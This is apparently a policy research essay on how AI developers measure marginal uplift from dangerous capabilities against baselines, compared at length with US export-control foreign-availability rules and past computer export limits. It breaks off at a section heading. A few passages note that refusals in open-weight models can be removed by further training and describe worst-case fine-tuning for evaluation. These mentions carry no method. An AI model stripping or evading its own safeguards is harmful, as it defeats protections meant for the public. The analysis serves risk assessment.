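# Marginal uplift when a dangerous capability is already widely available

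## Uplift, baselines and the question of what is already available

Before releasing a new AI model, developers usually test whether it could help someone do serious damage, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Many of these tests try to measure uplift, which is how much a given AI model increases a person's ability to do something harmful. The results go into a risk assessment, which informs the decision whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. A common objection to holding a model back is that people can already get the same help elsewhere. Companies and governments disagree about how much that objection should count. Export control officials have been arguing about a very similar objection for decades.

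Suppose a developer tests its new model by having people with no laboratory training attempt a harmful task. Those who use the model succeed more often than those who have only the internet. The developer then repeats the test with a model that anyone can download for free, and that group does nearly as well as the group with the new model. The developer could accurately report that the new model helps novices do the task, which is a reason to hold it back, or that it adds almost nothing to what novices can already do, which is a reason to release it.

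That case is invented, but OpenAI faced something close to it in August 2025 with gpt-oss, two downloadable models. Its researchers retrained the models to be as capable as possible in dangerous domains, then compared them with three downloadable Chinese models and with OpenAI's own o3, which the public could not download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the retrained models fell below o3 overall and matched or slightly exceeded the best existing downloadable models on biology benchmarks. Developers can now cite stronger models as already available. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 for download on July 27, 2026, and Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that independent measures place it within one generation of the American frontier.

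The same argument appears in debates about regulation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban on downloadable models would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because bad actors abroad would download them anyway. The article likens this to the gun lobby's line that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Neither the claim nor the comparison settles much until someone checks whether the bad actors could get the same help from the downloaded models.

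### The terms

Uplift is the help a person gets from using a model. A model can score well on a virology exam and still give an amateur no uplift if the amateur struggles with handling cells rather than knowing facts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how organizations use the word differently. RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) associates the word with harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses it, and when it does, it means the improvement of one model version over another. Two developers who both report "low uplift" may therefore be referring to different quantities.

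A baseline is the situation against which someone measures uplift or added risk. The opening case has two baselines, novices with only the internet and novices with the downloadable model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several that AI developers could choose, including human performance on the task, the world at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. A baseline can also shift without anyone intending it. Search engines now build AI into their results, so an "internet only" group may be getting AI help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, suggests that researchers may need to block some search engines and websites.

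The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Total risk is the risk from all sources, and marginal risk is the risk a model adds over a stated baseline. Suppose some kind of attack has a 2 in 1,000 chance of happening this year, and releasing a model would raise the chance to 2.1 in 1,000. The marginal risk is then 0.1 in 1,000 and the total risk is 2.1 in 1,000. A regulator could reasonably tolerate the marginal risk and still be alarmed by the total.

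In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for looking at marginal risk, using the example of a language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen. The same information is on the open internet, so the model's output is less alarming than it may first sound. They checked seven studies of misuse against their own list of what a full analysis needs, such as an account of existing risk and existing defenses, and found six incomplete. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. As Williams and colleagues point out, catastrophes are rare, and there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability.

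Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that encode what it has learned. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are examples. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through an interface its developer controls. A developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse an open release, because nobody can recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. Employees of Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, helped write the paper.

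Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous capabilities or stealing its weights. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out answers about nerve agents, and strictly limiting which employees can copy the weights. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. So when an open-weight model refuses a dangerous request, an evaluator learns very little about what a determined person could get out of it.

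A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, cites Meta's threshold of PhD-level proficiency in biology in a scenario where that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Organizations in established risk management use explicit methods to decide how much risk is tolerable, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), frontier AI mostly relies on capability thresholds instead. A dispute over whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore determine which safeguards it gets.

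The last term is counterfactual availability, the extent to which the people of concern could get the same capability without the model under assessment. It depends on who those people are. The weights of a very large model may be free to download, but Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. A state laboratory can do this, but a lone amateur with a laptop probably can't unless a hosting company runs the model for them, in which case the company may be monitoring its use. Williams and colleagues add that a bad actor must know that the more dangerous model exists and be able to switch to it easily.

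### Five points or one

The following numbers for the opening case are invented. Of every hundred novices who attempt the task, 5 succeed with only the internet, 9 succeed with the existing open-weight model, and 10 succeed with the new model.

| Baseline | Success at the baseline | Success with the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Existing open-weight model | 9% | 10% | 1 point |

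Both rows describe the same new model, but the first uses a pre-AI baseline (without modern AI systems) and the second a post-AI baseline (including the most risk-enabling models already available). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tests for weapons and hacking risks have typically used web search as the comparison.

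The one-point figure depends heavily on which model came out first. If the new model had been released before the open-weight model, its developer would have had to report five points of uplift. The developer of the open-weight model, which is slightly weaker, could then have reported none.

How the developer expresses the difference also matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a ratio, success with AI divided by success without it. The new model scores 2.0 against the internet and about 1.1 against the open-weight model. A ratio has no units, so evaluators can use it to compare very different tasks, but it hides the absolute size of the change. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% also scores 2.0, and the ratio is infinite for a novice who had no chance unaided. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute terms instead, because heart attacks kill far more people than sharks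 do, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be much worse than a 5% rise in shark deaths. In absolute terms, one percentage point means ten more successes for every thousand people who try, and whether that is a small increase depends on the task.

Both rows of the table are extremes. The first assumes that none of the novices would otherwise have used the open-weight model, and the second assumes that all of them would. Let *a* be the share who would. Without the new model, the group's success rate is then 5 + 4*a* percent, so the uplift from the new model is

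10 − (5 + 4*a*) = 5 − 4*a* points.

If half of them would have found the open-weight model and got it working, the answer is three points. That share is the counterfactual availability, *a*, and much of the argument about what is "already out there" is about the value of *a*. An experimenter who gives every participant the open-weight model, installed and ready to use, assumes that *a* is 1.

Small uplifts are also hard to detect statistically. With the usual conventions (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), an experimenter needs about 430 people in each group to tell a 10% success rate from a 5% one, and about 13,500 in each to tell 10% from 9%. Hardly anyone will run a trial that large on a dangerous task. So when a developer reports no detectable difference from an existing model, the first thing to check is whether the study was large enough to detect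 one.

### An older version of the question

United States export law is a useful comparison because its officials have had to decide when a restriction is pointless. The government requires a licence to sell certain goods, software and technology abroad. Exporters sometimes object that the customer can buy the same thing from a foreign supplier, so the licence loses American sales without stopping anyone. The regulations include a test for such claims, called foreign availability. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the country concerned must be able to get the item in fact, from a source outside the United States, in comparable quality and in enough quantity to make the control ineffective. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that the item meets this test, the department can remove the licence requirement, though the president can keep the control on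 national security grounds. Past claims about specific products are on record, and some are old enough to show how they turned out. Export controls have also applied to advanced AI models themselves since the Commerce Department extended them in June 2026, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The comparison is imperfect because the export test is about what a country can obtain, while an AI assessment is often about what one person can do.

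### Where the numbers could come from

The developer in the example needs a source for the 5, the 9, the 10 and the value of *a*, and a rule for acting on them. Legal determinations help with the rule because they show what officials have accepted as proof that something is available. For export claims, the eCFR lists foreign manufacturers' catalogs, trade articles, photographs and eyewitness depositions. Case records, first for computers and encryption and more recently for AI models, show what happened when companies claimed that something was already available, and whether those claims held up. Company policies, and the laws that now accompany them, show which baseline a developer may use and what it may do when a rival releases something equally dangerous with weaker safeguards.

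The most direct source for the numbers themselves is a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model. A good trial can provide the 5 and the 10 and show that the model caused the difference. Estimating harm from those numbers requires a risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, has analysts first estimate each parameter of an attack scenario in which no language models are used, then work out how much risk the models add. Comparative tests, such as OpenAI's for gpt-oss, put the new model and its existing rivals through the same tasks. They are the cheapest way to examine the gap between the 9 and the 10, but they often involve no human participants, so they don't show what a novice could do with either model.

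All of these figures go out of date. Measurements of spread track the lag between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Bengio and colleagues put the general lag at less than a year in early 2026, judging by prominent benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the gap in hacking ability as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. On that view, help that will be downloadable in nine months is not yet available, and the delay has some value. Observed misuse is the evidence closest to *a*. It can show whether the people of concern downloaded the capable models that were freely available, and what they did with them.

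## The foreign availability test in United States export law

From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted sales of militarily useful commercial products to the Soviet bloc, coordinating through an informal group called the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Until the early 1970s American officials could restrict a product even if the Soviet Union could easily buy it elsewhere. *Export Controls* (1988), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces the change to 1977, when Congress told the president to stop controlling items available from other countries unless national security required the controls. The Export Administration Act of 1979 kept the rule, which in the U.S. Code covered goods "available without restriction" abroad, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality.

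Congress strengthened the rule in 1985 because it wanted export controls on fewer products. It created an Office of Foreign Availability in the Commerce Department and told the department to write regulations for judging claims of foreign availability. Those regulations are now Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations. The current text is in *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export licensing within the Commerce Department.

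Part 768 applies only to national security controls. If the government also restricts an item for foreign policy reasons, it can keep requiring a licence no matter how many foreign suppliers there are. Part 768 also excludes a large group of encryption products.

### Making a claim

Any company, person or trade association can submit a claim of foreign availability, as can the technical advisory committees, which advise the Commerce Department on particular kinds of technology. The Secretary of Commerce can also start an assessment without a claim. The committees can certify availability only to "controlled countries", a list of 25 states that includes Russia, China and North Korea. It still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004.

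If the Bureau refuses a licence, the exporter has 90 days to argue that the customer can get the same item elsewhere. If the claim succeeds, the Bureau approves that one sale. An exporter can also ask at any time for decontrol, which removes the licence requirement on the item altogether.

The claim should name the foreign product and its maker, compare its performance with the American one, and give whatever is known about foreign production and sales. It should also explain how far the foreign product relies on American technology and list any controlled American parts in it. The Bureau then decides whether there is enough evidence to believe that foreign availability may exist. If there isn't, it looks for more. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance*, the Bureau returns unsupported claims and explains why.

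### The four criteria

The Bureau can recommend a finding of foreign availability only if the item meets all four criteria. An appendix to Part 768 lists evidence that the Bureau has found useful for each.

An item is *available-in-fact* to a country if someone makes it there or the country can obtain it from a third country. Claimants can show this with sales receipts, shipping documents, local advertisements or an eyewitness report of the item in operation. A letter from a named company official also helps if it states that the company legally can and would sell the item to that country.

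There is an exception for goods that allies control. Suppose a buyer in Brazil wants a machine that American and German firms both make, and that Germany controls in cooperation with the United States. If the buyer could get the German machine only under a German national security licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security would not ordinarily treat it as available. This makes sense because a German official checks the buyer much as an American one would. Part 768 states this exception only for non-controlled countries such as Brazil. For controlled countries, under the 1979 Act as amended, goods still counted as available if the Secretary judged an ally's export restrictions to be ineffective, and an item's presence on that country's control list was not enough to prove that the restrictions worked.

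The second criterion is a *non-US source*, meaning a supplier outside US jurisdiction. Claimants can submit lists of components and their makers, or evidence that the foreign manufacturer has no financial link to an American company. They can also submit a patent suit that an American producer lost, since it suggests the foreign technology is independent. If the foreign machine depends on controlled American parts, the United States may still be able to cut off the supply. GAO found that officials in the 1980s assumed a product met this criterion unless they had clear evidence of controlled American components.

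*Sufficient quantity* is the amount that would make the control ineffective. For a controlled country, that is enough to meet its military needs, so that American sales would not contribute significantly to its military potential. A prototype at a trade fair wouldn't show that an army could equip itself with the item. Useful evidence includes serial production, foreign inventories, spare factory capacity and an expert estimate of what the country needs.

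An item is of *comparable quality* if it has the characteristics that the control list specifies and resembles the controlled item in key respects. These include function, technological approach, performance thresholds, service life and "any other attribute relevant to the purpose for which the control was placed". So if officials control a machine because of its precision, a foreign machine that is cheaper and faster but less precise isn't of comparable quality. Claimants can offer as evidence a sample, operating manuals, statements from users, or a comparative test by an independent laboratory.

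The Bureau normally wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion, and it considers where the evidence came from and whether other evidence contradicts it. But officials have often had to settle for brochures, which show only what a manufacturer hopes to sell. GAO pointed out that the foreign manufacturer and the Soviet bloc buyer were most likely to know about costs, actual sales and military needs, but were unlikely to tell the Commerce Department. GAO also examined the Defense Department's evidence in two cases where Defense disputed Commerce's draft findings, and found that it was also generally inconclusive. Most of it was the personal knowledge of Defense's engineers and consultants.

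### From claim to decision

When the Bureau accepts a claim, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It also notifies the Departments of Defense and State and the intelligence agencies, which must share what they know and can comment on drafts. The Bureau then advises the Secretary of Commerce, who decides within four months of the start of the assessment. The claimant must have an answer within five months. The limit is 90 days for a certification from an advisory committee, and assessments that the Secretary starts have no deadline.

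The time limit starts when the Bureau decides that it has enough evidence to proceed, which can be well after it receives the claim. Cases took much longer before Congress set firm deadlines. GAO found that the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments by July 1987 and had completed nine of them. Those nine took 16 months on average, and one unfinished case had been open for 47 months. GAO attributed much of the delay to Commerce's reluctance to publish findings that the Defense Department opposed. Commerce denied being reluctant. Defense often disputed draft findings that an item was available, but it had never opposed a finding that an item was unavailable.

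Of the nine completed cases, two led to decontrol, for automatic wafer saws and a type of infrared laser detector. In three more, officials concluded that the existing rules did not require a licence anyway, and in the other four they found no foreign availability. That is not much for a decade of legislation. GAO had already testified to Congress the previous year, in *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987), that the 1985 amendments had not reduced the number of controlled products as intended.

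Congress responded in 1988 by amending the Act so that if the Secretary failed to publish an answer to a licence applicant's claim in time, the government could no longer require a licence for the item. The U.S. Code also required the Secretary to accept an applicant's written claim if "reasonable evidence" supported it, unless "reliable evidence" contradicted it. Part 768 defines reasonable evidence as relevant and credible, and reliable evidence as relevant, credible and dependable. The government therefore needed better evidence to reject a claim than the exporter needed to make one, which mattered a great deal because usually nobody had good evidence. Part 768 itself contains neither the automatic lapse of the licence requirement nor the presumption in favour of the applicant.

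If the Secretary finds that an item is available to non-controlled countries, the Bureau decontrols it for them or approves the licence in question, unless the president intervenes. For controlled countries, allies also review the proposal, because the United States has usually agreed the control with them. Part 768 provides for up to four months of review by "the former COCOM regime", but the United States now takes such proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a later agreement among exporting countries. A claimant who loses can appeal.

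When the Secretary decontrols an item because of foreign availability, similar items that are no more capable must also be decontrolled, since it would be odd to require a license for a slow machine but not for a fast one. The rule does not cover items that are more capable than the foreign one. In its comments on GAO's review, the Commerce Department explained that decontrol often meant redrawing the technical limits so that only items with foreign equivalents were decontrolled.

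The other rule concerns exporters who challenge refused licences one at a time. Suppose a country wants fifty machines for a military program, and the only foreign supplier has five to sell. Ten American exporters each apply to sell five machines, and each cites that same supplier. Each claim looks sound separately, but if officials approve all ten, the country gets its fifty machines. Part 768 therefore states that the licence procedure is not meant to remove a control through instalments that add up to a sufficient quantity. The Secretary will also refuse a licence if approving it would itself make the control ineffective.

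The Bureau can review a finding and recommend changing the control if it learns that foreign availability has ended, for example because a foreign manufacturer went out of business or its government began restricting exports. It can do the same if it learns that foreign availability has arisen since an earlier refusal.

### When the president keeps the control

Under Part 768, the president can keep a control despite a finding of foreign availability only if the president determines that removing it would harm national security. This decision is called a national security override. The Bureau must publish a short explanation of it with an estimate of the economic cost, and nobody can appeal it.

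According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 768.7 Procedures*, after an override the government must "actively pursue negotiations" with the countries where the item is available, to get them to stop supplying it. It has six months to do this, and the president can add up to twelve more by certifying to Congress that the talks are progressing and that removing the control would still harm national security. If the item is still available when the negotiations end, the Bureau must decontrol it for the destinations in the assessment.

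An override therefore lasts at most 18 months unless the negotiations succeed. A president who thinks an item is too dangerous to sell can't use this procedure to control it indefinitely while other countries sell it freely. The Defense Department asked for overrides in four cases, and in 1987 the president declined three of them. Those three cases concerned jig grinders, which are machine tools; wire bonders, which attach fine wires to computer chips; and a class of small computers.

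### Chinese etching machines, 2014 to 2015

A more recent foreign availability claim succeeded. On July 16, 2014, SEMI, a trade association for companies that supply chip manufacturers, claimed that China was making its own plasma etching machines, which cut circuit patterns into silicon. American companies needed a licence to sell the more precise machines to China because chips made with them go into radars and military communications as well as phones.

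The control covered machines designed for features of 65 nanometres or less that etched evenly across the silicon wafer, with a variation of at most 10% on a specified measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (September 2014) asked the public to name Chinese models that met these limits and to provide production figures, sales and any test results within 15 days.

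Officials also visited a manufacturer in China whose equipment met the limits and a chip factory there that was using a Chinese machine. In the Federal Register (2015) notice of February 9, the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau concluded that the machines were available to China from a Chinese source, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. This conclusion came five months after the formal start and almost seven after SEMI submitted its claim. The visits were good evidence that the machines existed and that a factory was using them, but the notice gives no production figures, so outsiders can't check how officials decided that the quantity was sufficient.

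The Bureau asked the State Department to propose removing the control from the Wassenaar list. At first, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) only made the machines eligible for a licence exception for civil customers. American companies could sell to a Chinese phone chip manufacturer without applying for a licence each time, but the exception did not cover military customers. A finding of availability can therefore loosen a control for some buyers without removing it for all.

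### The test since 2018

Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act in 2018 and replaced it with the Export Control Reform Act. The new Act's *Additional authorities* section in the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to have a process for assessing whether comparable foreign items are available in sufficient quantity to make a control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity", but the section doesn't specify the mechanism, which could be decontrol or an attempt to get other countries to restrict the item. The old law was stricter, because it barred the Secretary from requiring a licence after a finding of availability unless the president objected.

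The U.S. Code also provides that regulations in force in August 2018 continue until someone changes or revokes them, so Part 768 still applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's web page *Foreign Availability Assessments* still cites the 1979 Act as the program's authority, while the Commerce Department's paperwork cites the 2018 Act. The basic reasoning remains in the current law, whose policy section describes controls that the United States imposes alone on widely available items as "generally" less effective. The Bureau also considers availability before it restricts anything. Its *Office of Technology Evaluation (OTE)* page describes staff assessing the foreign availability of emerging technologies to help design controls.

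Companies rarely use the procedure. Federal agencies have to estimate how much time the public spends giving them information, and the Department of Commerce's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates two respondents for foreign availability claims, at 255 hours each. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement* for an earlier renewal of the information collection divides the 255 hours into 105 for the claimant's submission and 15 for each of ten other people who provide supporting information. The Bureau expected two submissions a year and rejected an automated system because it receives so few.

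Even two a year may be too high. The Department of Commerce's 2007 and 2016 notices, both titled *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, gave exactly the same figures. The estimate hasn't changed in 19 years, so officials probably copy it from one renewal to the next rather than count real claims. The Bureau's guidance uses the etching case from 2014 as its example of a decontrol assessment. Company officials had told GAO in the 1980s that industry would not use the program unless it led to positive findings and decontrol.

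The small number of cases limits their usefulness as evidence. They can't show how often claims of availability are true, since companies choose which claims to submit and most companies never submit any. The criteria are more useful than the statistics because they separate several things that people tend to treat as the same when they say something is "already out there".

### The four criteria applied to an AI model

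A developer makes a similar claim when it argues for releasing a model because a rival's is already available. The four criteria need some rewording to fit this claim.

| Criterion | In export law | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable quality | The foreign item matches the controlled one in the characteristics that led to the control | The other model performs as well on the harmful task |
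| Available-in-fact | The country makes the item or can obtain it from a third country | The people of concern can use the other model without effective safeguards |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside American jurisdiction | The supplier is independent of the developer making the claim |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to meet the country's military needs | The people of concern have enough computing power and skill to use the other model for harm |

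Similar scores on general benchmarks are commonly cited, but they do not establish *comparable quality*. If the concern is that a model could help an amateur grow a virus, a rival's equal average score in mathematics and coding is irrelevant. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with downloadable Chinese models was better evidence because it measured biology performance directly, though it still compared benchmark scores rather than the success of amateurs. The officials in the etching case had two published technical limits to check. An AI developer would need a similar measure, such as the success rate of novices on a stated task, and would have to decide in advance how close the results must be to count as comparable.

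The rule about less capable items is also useful for AI models. If an open-weight model is really available, its availability can justify releasing other models that are no better at the harmful task. Releasing a model that is even slightly better requires a separate argument about the difference.

A closed model with effective safeguards should not count as *available-in-fact* for the purpose those safeguards block. OpenAI's o3 was already on the market and outperformed the retrained gpt-oss models overall, but because it was closed, OpenAI could refuse requests and close accounts. That is close to the German machine that a buyer can get only under a German licence. By analogy with the old law on leaky foreign controls, if people can easily get around a model's refusals, the capability is available whatever the company's usage policy says. The policy proves very little by itself, so the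 assessor has to test the rival's safeguards as well as its model.

The requirement of a *non-US source* is mostly about nationality in export law, but the reason for it also applies to AI models. A restriction is pointless only if the alternative would exist anyway. A developer who released an earlier model for download cannot treat that model as an independent source, because each release would then help to justify the next. If a rival trained its model on answers from the developer's closed model, the rival's existing model is available regardless, but its next version may depend on continued access to the developer's models. Part 768 addresses the same problem when it calls for claimants to describe how far the foreign item relies on American technology.

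*Sufficient quantity* needs the most rewording to fit AI models. For machines, officials compare production with what a country's military needs. Copying a model's weights requires no manufacturing, so computing power and skill are the scarce resources. People can rent computing power from a hosting company, but skill is harder to buy. The same model may therefore be much more available to a trained virologist than to an amateur.

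Export law requires all four criteria together, which is a stricter standard than most public arguments about AI use. A downloadable model with the right capability usually meets the second criterion easily, since anyone can remove its refusals, and it often meets the third. Those two are the easiest to prove, and the debate tends to end before anyone has shown that the model is as good at the harmful task or that the people of concern could make it work.

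### Where the comparison weakens

A foreign factory might have five machines to sell this year, and officials can reasonably ask whether five is enough. Once a developer posts a model's weights online, there is no limit on the number of copies. An availability claim about an open-weight model is therefore stronger than the same claim about a machine, provided that the model really is comparable. The rule against piecemeal licences also has no direct equivalent for open releases, because officials can approve five machines and refuse the next fifty, but a developer can't publish a small quantity of weights. Capability does accumulate, however, through a series of releases that each add a little.

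The export test also applies to a named country, whose military needs intelligence agencies can try to estimate. Once China has all the etching machines it needs, one more American machine makes little difference. Misuse of AI could come from states, criminal groups or individuals whom nobody has identified, and there is no similar point at which more supply stops mattering. If ten people who want to cause harm already have a capable model, giving one to an eleventh still adds a possible attacker. The export test's yes-or-no result also suits one country better than a scattered population. In the notation of the earlier example, availability counts fully when *a*, the share of people who would otherwise use the existing model, is close to 1, and not at all when *a* is a half. Someone assessing an AI model can do better by estimating *a* and giving partial credit.

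If the Bureau had been wrong about the Chinese etching machines, it could have reopened the case and restored the restriction. The machines already sold would have stayed in China, but they would have worn out and needed parts, and American companies would have sold no more of them. A developer who publishes a model's weights after wrongly concluding that a capability is already available cannot withdraw them. The comparison with export law holds up better for a closed model, because the developer can cut off access if the finding turns out to be wrong. The same evidence of availability might therefore reasonably be enough for a closed release but not for an open one.

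The president's override loses much of its value for the same reason. Diplomats might persuade a government to stop a factory from exporting machines or to restrict a future model, but they can't retrieve a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The override also allows up to 18 months of negotiation, and open-weight models have recently been matching closed ones in less than a year, so the item under negotiation could be obsolete before the talks end.

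An exporter has a financial interest in showing that an item is available, and an AI developer has the same interest when it cites a rival's model. The 1979 Act gave the exporter's claim the benefit of the doubt, but the exporter still had to persuade the Commerce Department while the Defense Department argued the other side. Where no outside body reviews an AI developer's assessment, the developer decides whether its own evidence is good enough.

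## Availability claims for computers and encryption

Around 2000, two American industries won much looser export controls without having to pass the formal availability test. Computer makers argued that fast computers had become too common to police. Software companies argued that foreigners could already get strong encryption, which scrambles data so only someone with the right key can read it. Congress's auditors checked the computer makers' claims, and three groups of researchers surveyed encryption products, so both industries' claims can be compared with what was on the market.

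### How the computer limits rose

The United States restricted exports of fast computers because they help engineers design nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarines. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip, a good machine in 1998, scored about 408. From January 1996 officials sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for the first, which included Western Europe and Japan, and could sell almost no fast computers to the fourth, which included Iran and North Korea. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included China, India, Pakistan and Russia. Without a licence, civilian customers there could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS, and military customers could buy computers of up to 2,000.

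The limit for civilian customers rose to 12,300 in July 1999, to 20,000 and then 28,000 during 2000, to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later. In August 2000 President Clinton dropped the separate limit for military customers. GAO counted seven revisions between 1993 and 2002, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* gives improving technology as the reason for adjusting the limits. Some increase was unavoidable, and GAO noted that by 1999 a single Motorola processor exceeded the 2,000 limit. But Congress wanted to know why the limits should rise as far as they did. From November 1997, the president had to report to it on each increase, covering whether foreign countries could supply computers in the newly released range, what military uses those computers had, and how such uses would affect national security.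 GAO reviewed the increases from 1996 onwards and never found the justification fully adequate. In March 2001, according to LinuxSecurity's *GAO knocks computer export controls*, a GAO official told the Senate that the Clinton administration had failed to justify the increase it made in its last days in office.

### Too common to police

For the 1996 increase, officials relied heavily on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford University. The researchers concluded in 1995 that American-made computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already all over the world and "uncontrollable", and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997.

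The researchers looked at a computer's power, size and entry price, how easily the owner could upgrade it, how many units the maker sold, and whether it sold them directly or through resellers. A small, cheap computer that thousands of people buy through resellers is hard to track. After about two years the first owners start replacing their machines, and the manufacturer may not know where the old ones go. Some end up in countries that aren't supposed to have them. The researchers judged that stopping this would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay.

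GAO examined the study in 1998 and found no empirical evidence for that judgment. The researchers had not calculated what it would cost to stop the leaks, and their estimates of how many units would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. Officials had also applied the study inconsistently. They set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, although the study treated everything below 4,000 as beyond control, and could not explain the choice to GAO.

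Uncontrollability and foreign availability are separate arguments, although people often made them together. The foreign availability argument is that the customer in Beijing could buy an equivalent machine from, say, a Japanese company. The Stanford researchers argued that the government could not keep track of American machines, which could be true even of a product that only American companies make. The uncontrollability argument also calls for different evidence, such as records of how many machines have gone astray, and for different remedies. One suggestion to GAO was to modify exported computers physically so that nobody could upgrade them past the limit, which would be pointless if the customer could buy a faster Japanese one.

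The evidence that computers leaked past export controls was mixed. An unlicensed shipment of 17 computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million. Investigators could trace at least some of the computers that leaked. When GAO asked government agencies about diversions, they offered no evidence that any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer.

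GAO also investigated foreign availability, using the definition in the 1979 Act. Three Japanese companies competed with American ones worldwide. Two said they had sold no such computers to third-tier countries, and the third gave figures by region, which GAO couldn't use. A German company had made several sales there, while a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom all had export controls. China and India had built computers of roughly 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS, and an Energy Department official believed that Russia had never built one above 2,000. China had announced one of 13,000, but American officials could not confirm it. GAO concluded that third-tier countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. This was consistent with the Commerce Department's own 1995 market study, which had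 found that American manufacturers dominated worldwide.

Commerce replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept that made little sense in global markets. GAO pointed out that Commerce had told Congress the same year that the key to effective controls was setting them above the level of foreign availability.

The uncontrollability argument is also somewhat circular, because if a computer becomes uncontrollable after American companies have sold it openly for two years, each relaxation of export controls creates the grounds for the next. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that the United States helps create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. In 1999 GAO found that the growing supply of fast processors abroad came largely from American manufacturers, which exported them mostly without restriction.

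The July 1999 increase depended on two terms, "widely available" and "uncontrollable", that neither the law nor the regulations defined. GAO couldn't tell how officials had applied them. Officials had set the new civilian limit to match computers with eight Intel processors. The Defense Department said that computers with four and eight processors would sell in the millions, but an industry forecast the department had used put sales in 2000 at about 550,000 for four-processor computers and under 200,000 for eight-processor ones. Officials also suggested that owners could upgrade to eight processors without help, but three of the largest sellers said that customers had to come back to them to have the chip modified first. GAO recommended that Commerce define both terms, and Commerce answered that the terms required judgment.

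### Clusters

Clustering offered a better argument that computers could not be controlled, but officials made little use of it. In December 2000 GAO reported that people were linking ordinary, unrestricted computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president had set in August. A research centre in India had a cluster, and scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that the expertise to build them existed worldwide, including in China. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. The president discussed clustering in his reports to Congress that year but based the limits on industry forecasts of the chips due in the next six months.

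GAO did not conclude that the remaining limits were worthless. The Los Alamos scientists had also said that a cluster is harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, staff have to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. In October 2001 a Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of the machines American companies sold, though other officials in the department thought clustering had made all such controls ineffective. The State Department argued that most weapons calculations would take only slightly longer on uncontrolled computers.

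GAO replied that clustering is slower and more trouble for a country than using a ready-made machine, and that raising the limit removes those disadvantages. The disadvantages are a fair measure of the uplift a ready-made machine gives a country that already has clusters. The departments disagreed about how large that uplift was, and nobody had measured it for the countries concerned.

### Servers that had not arrived

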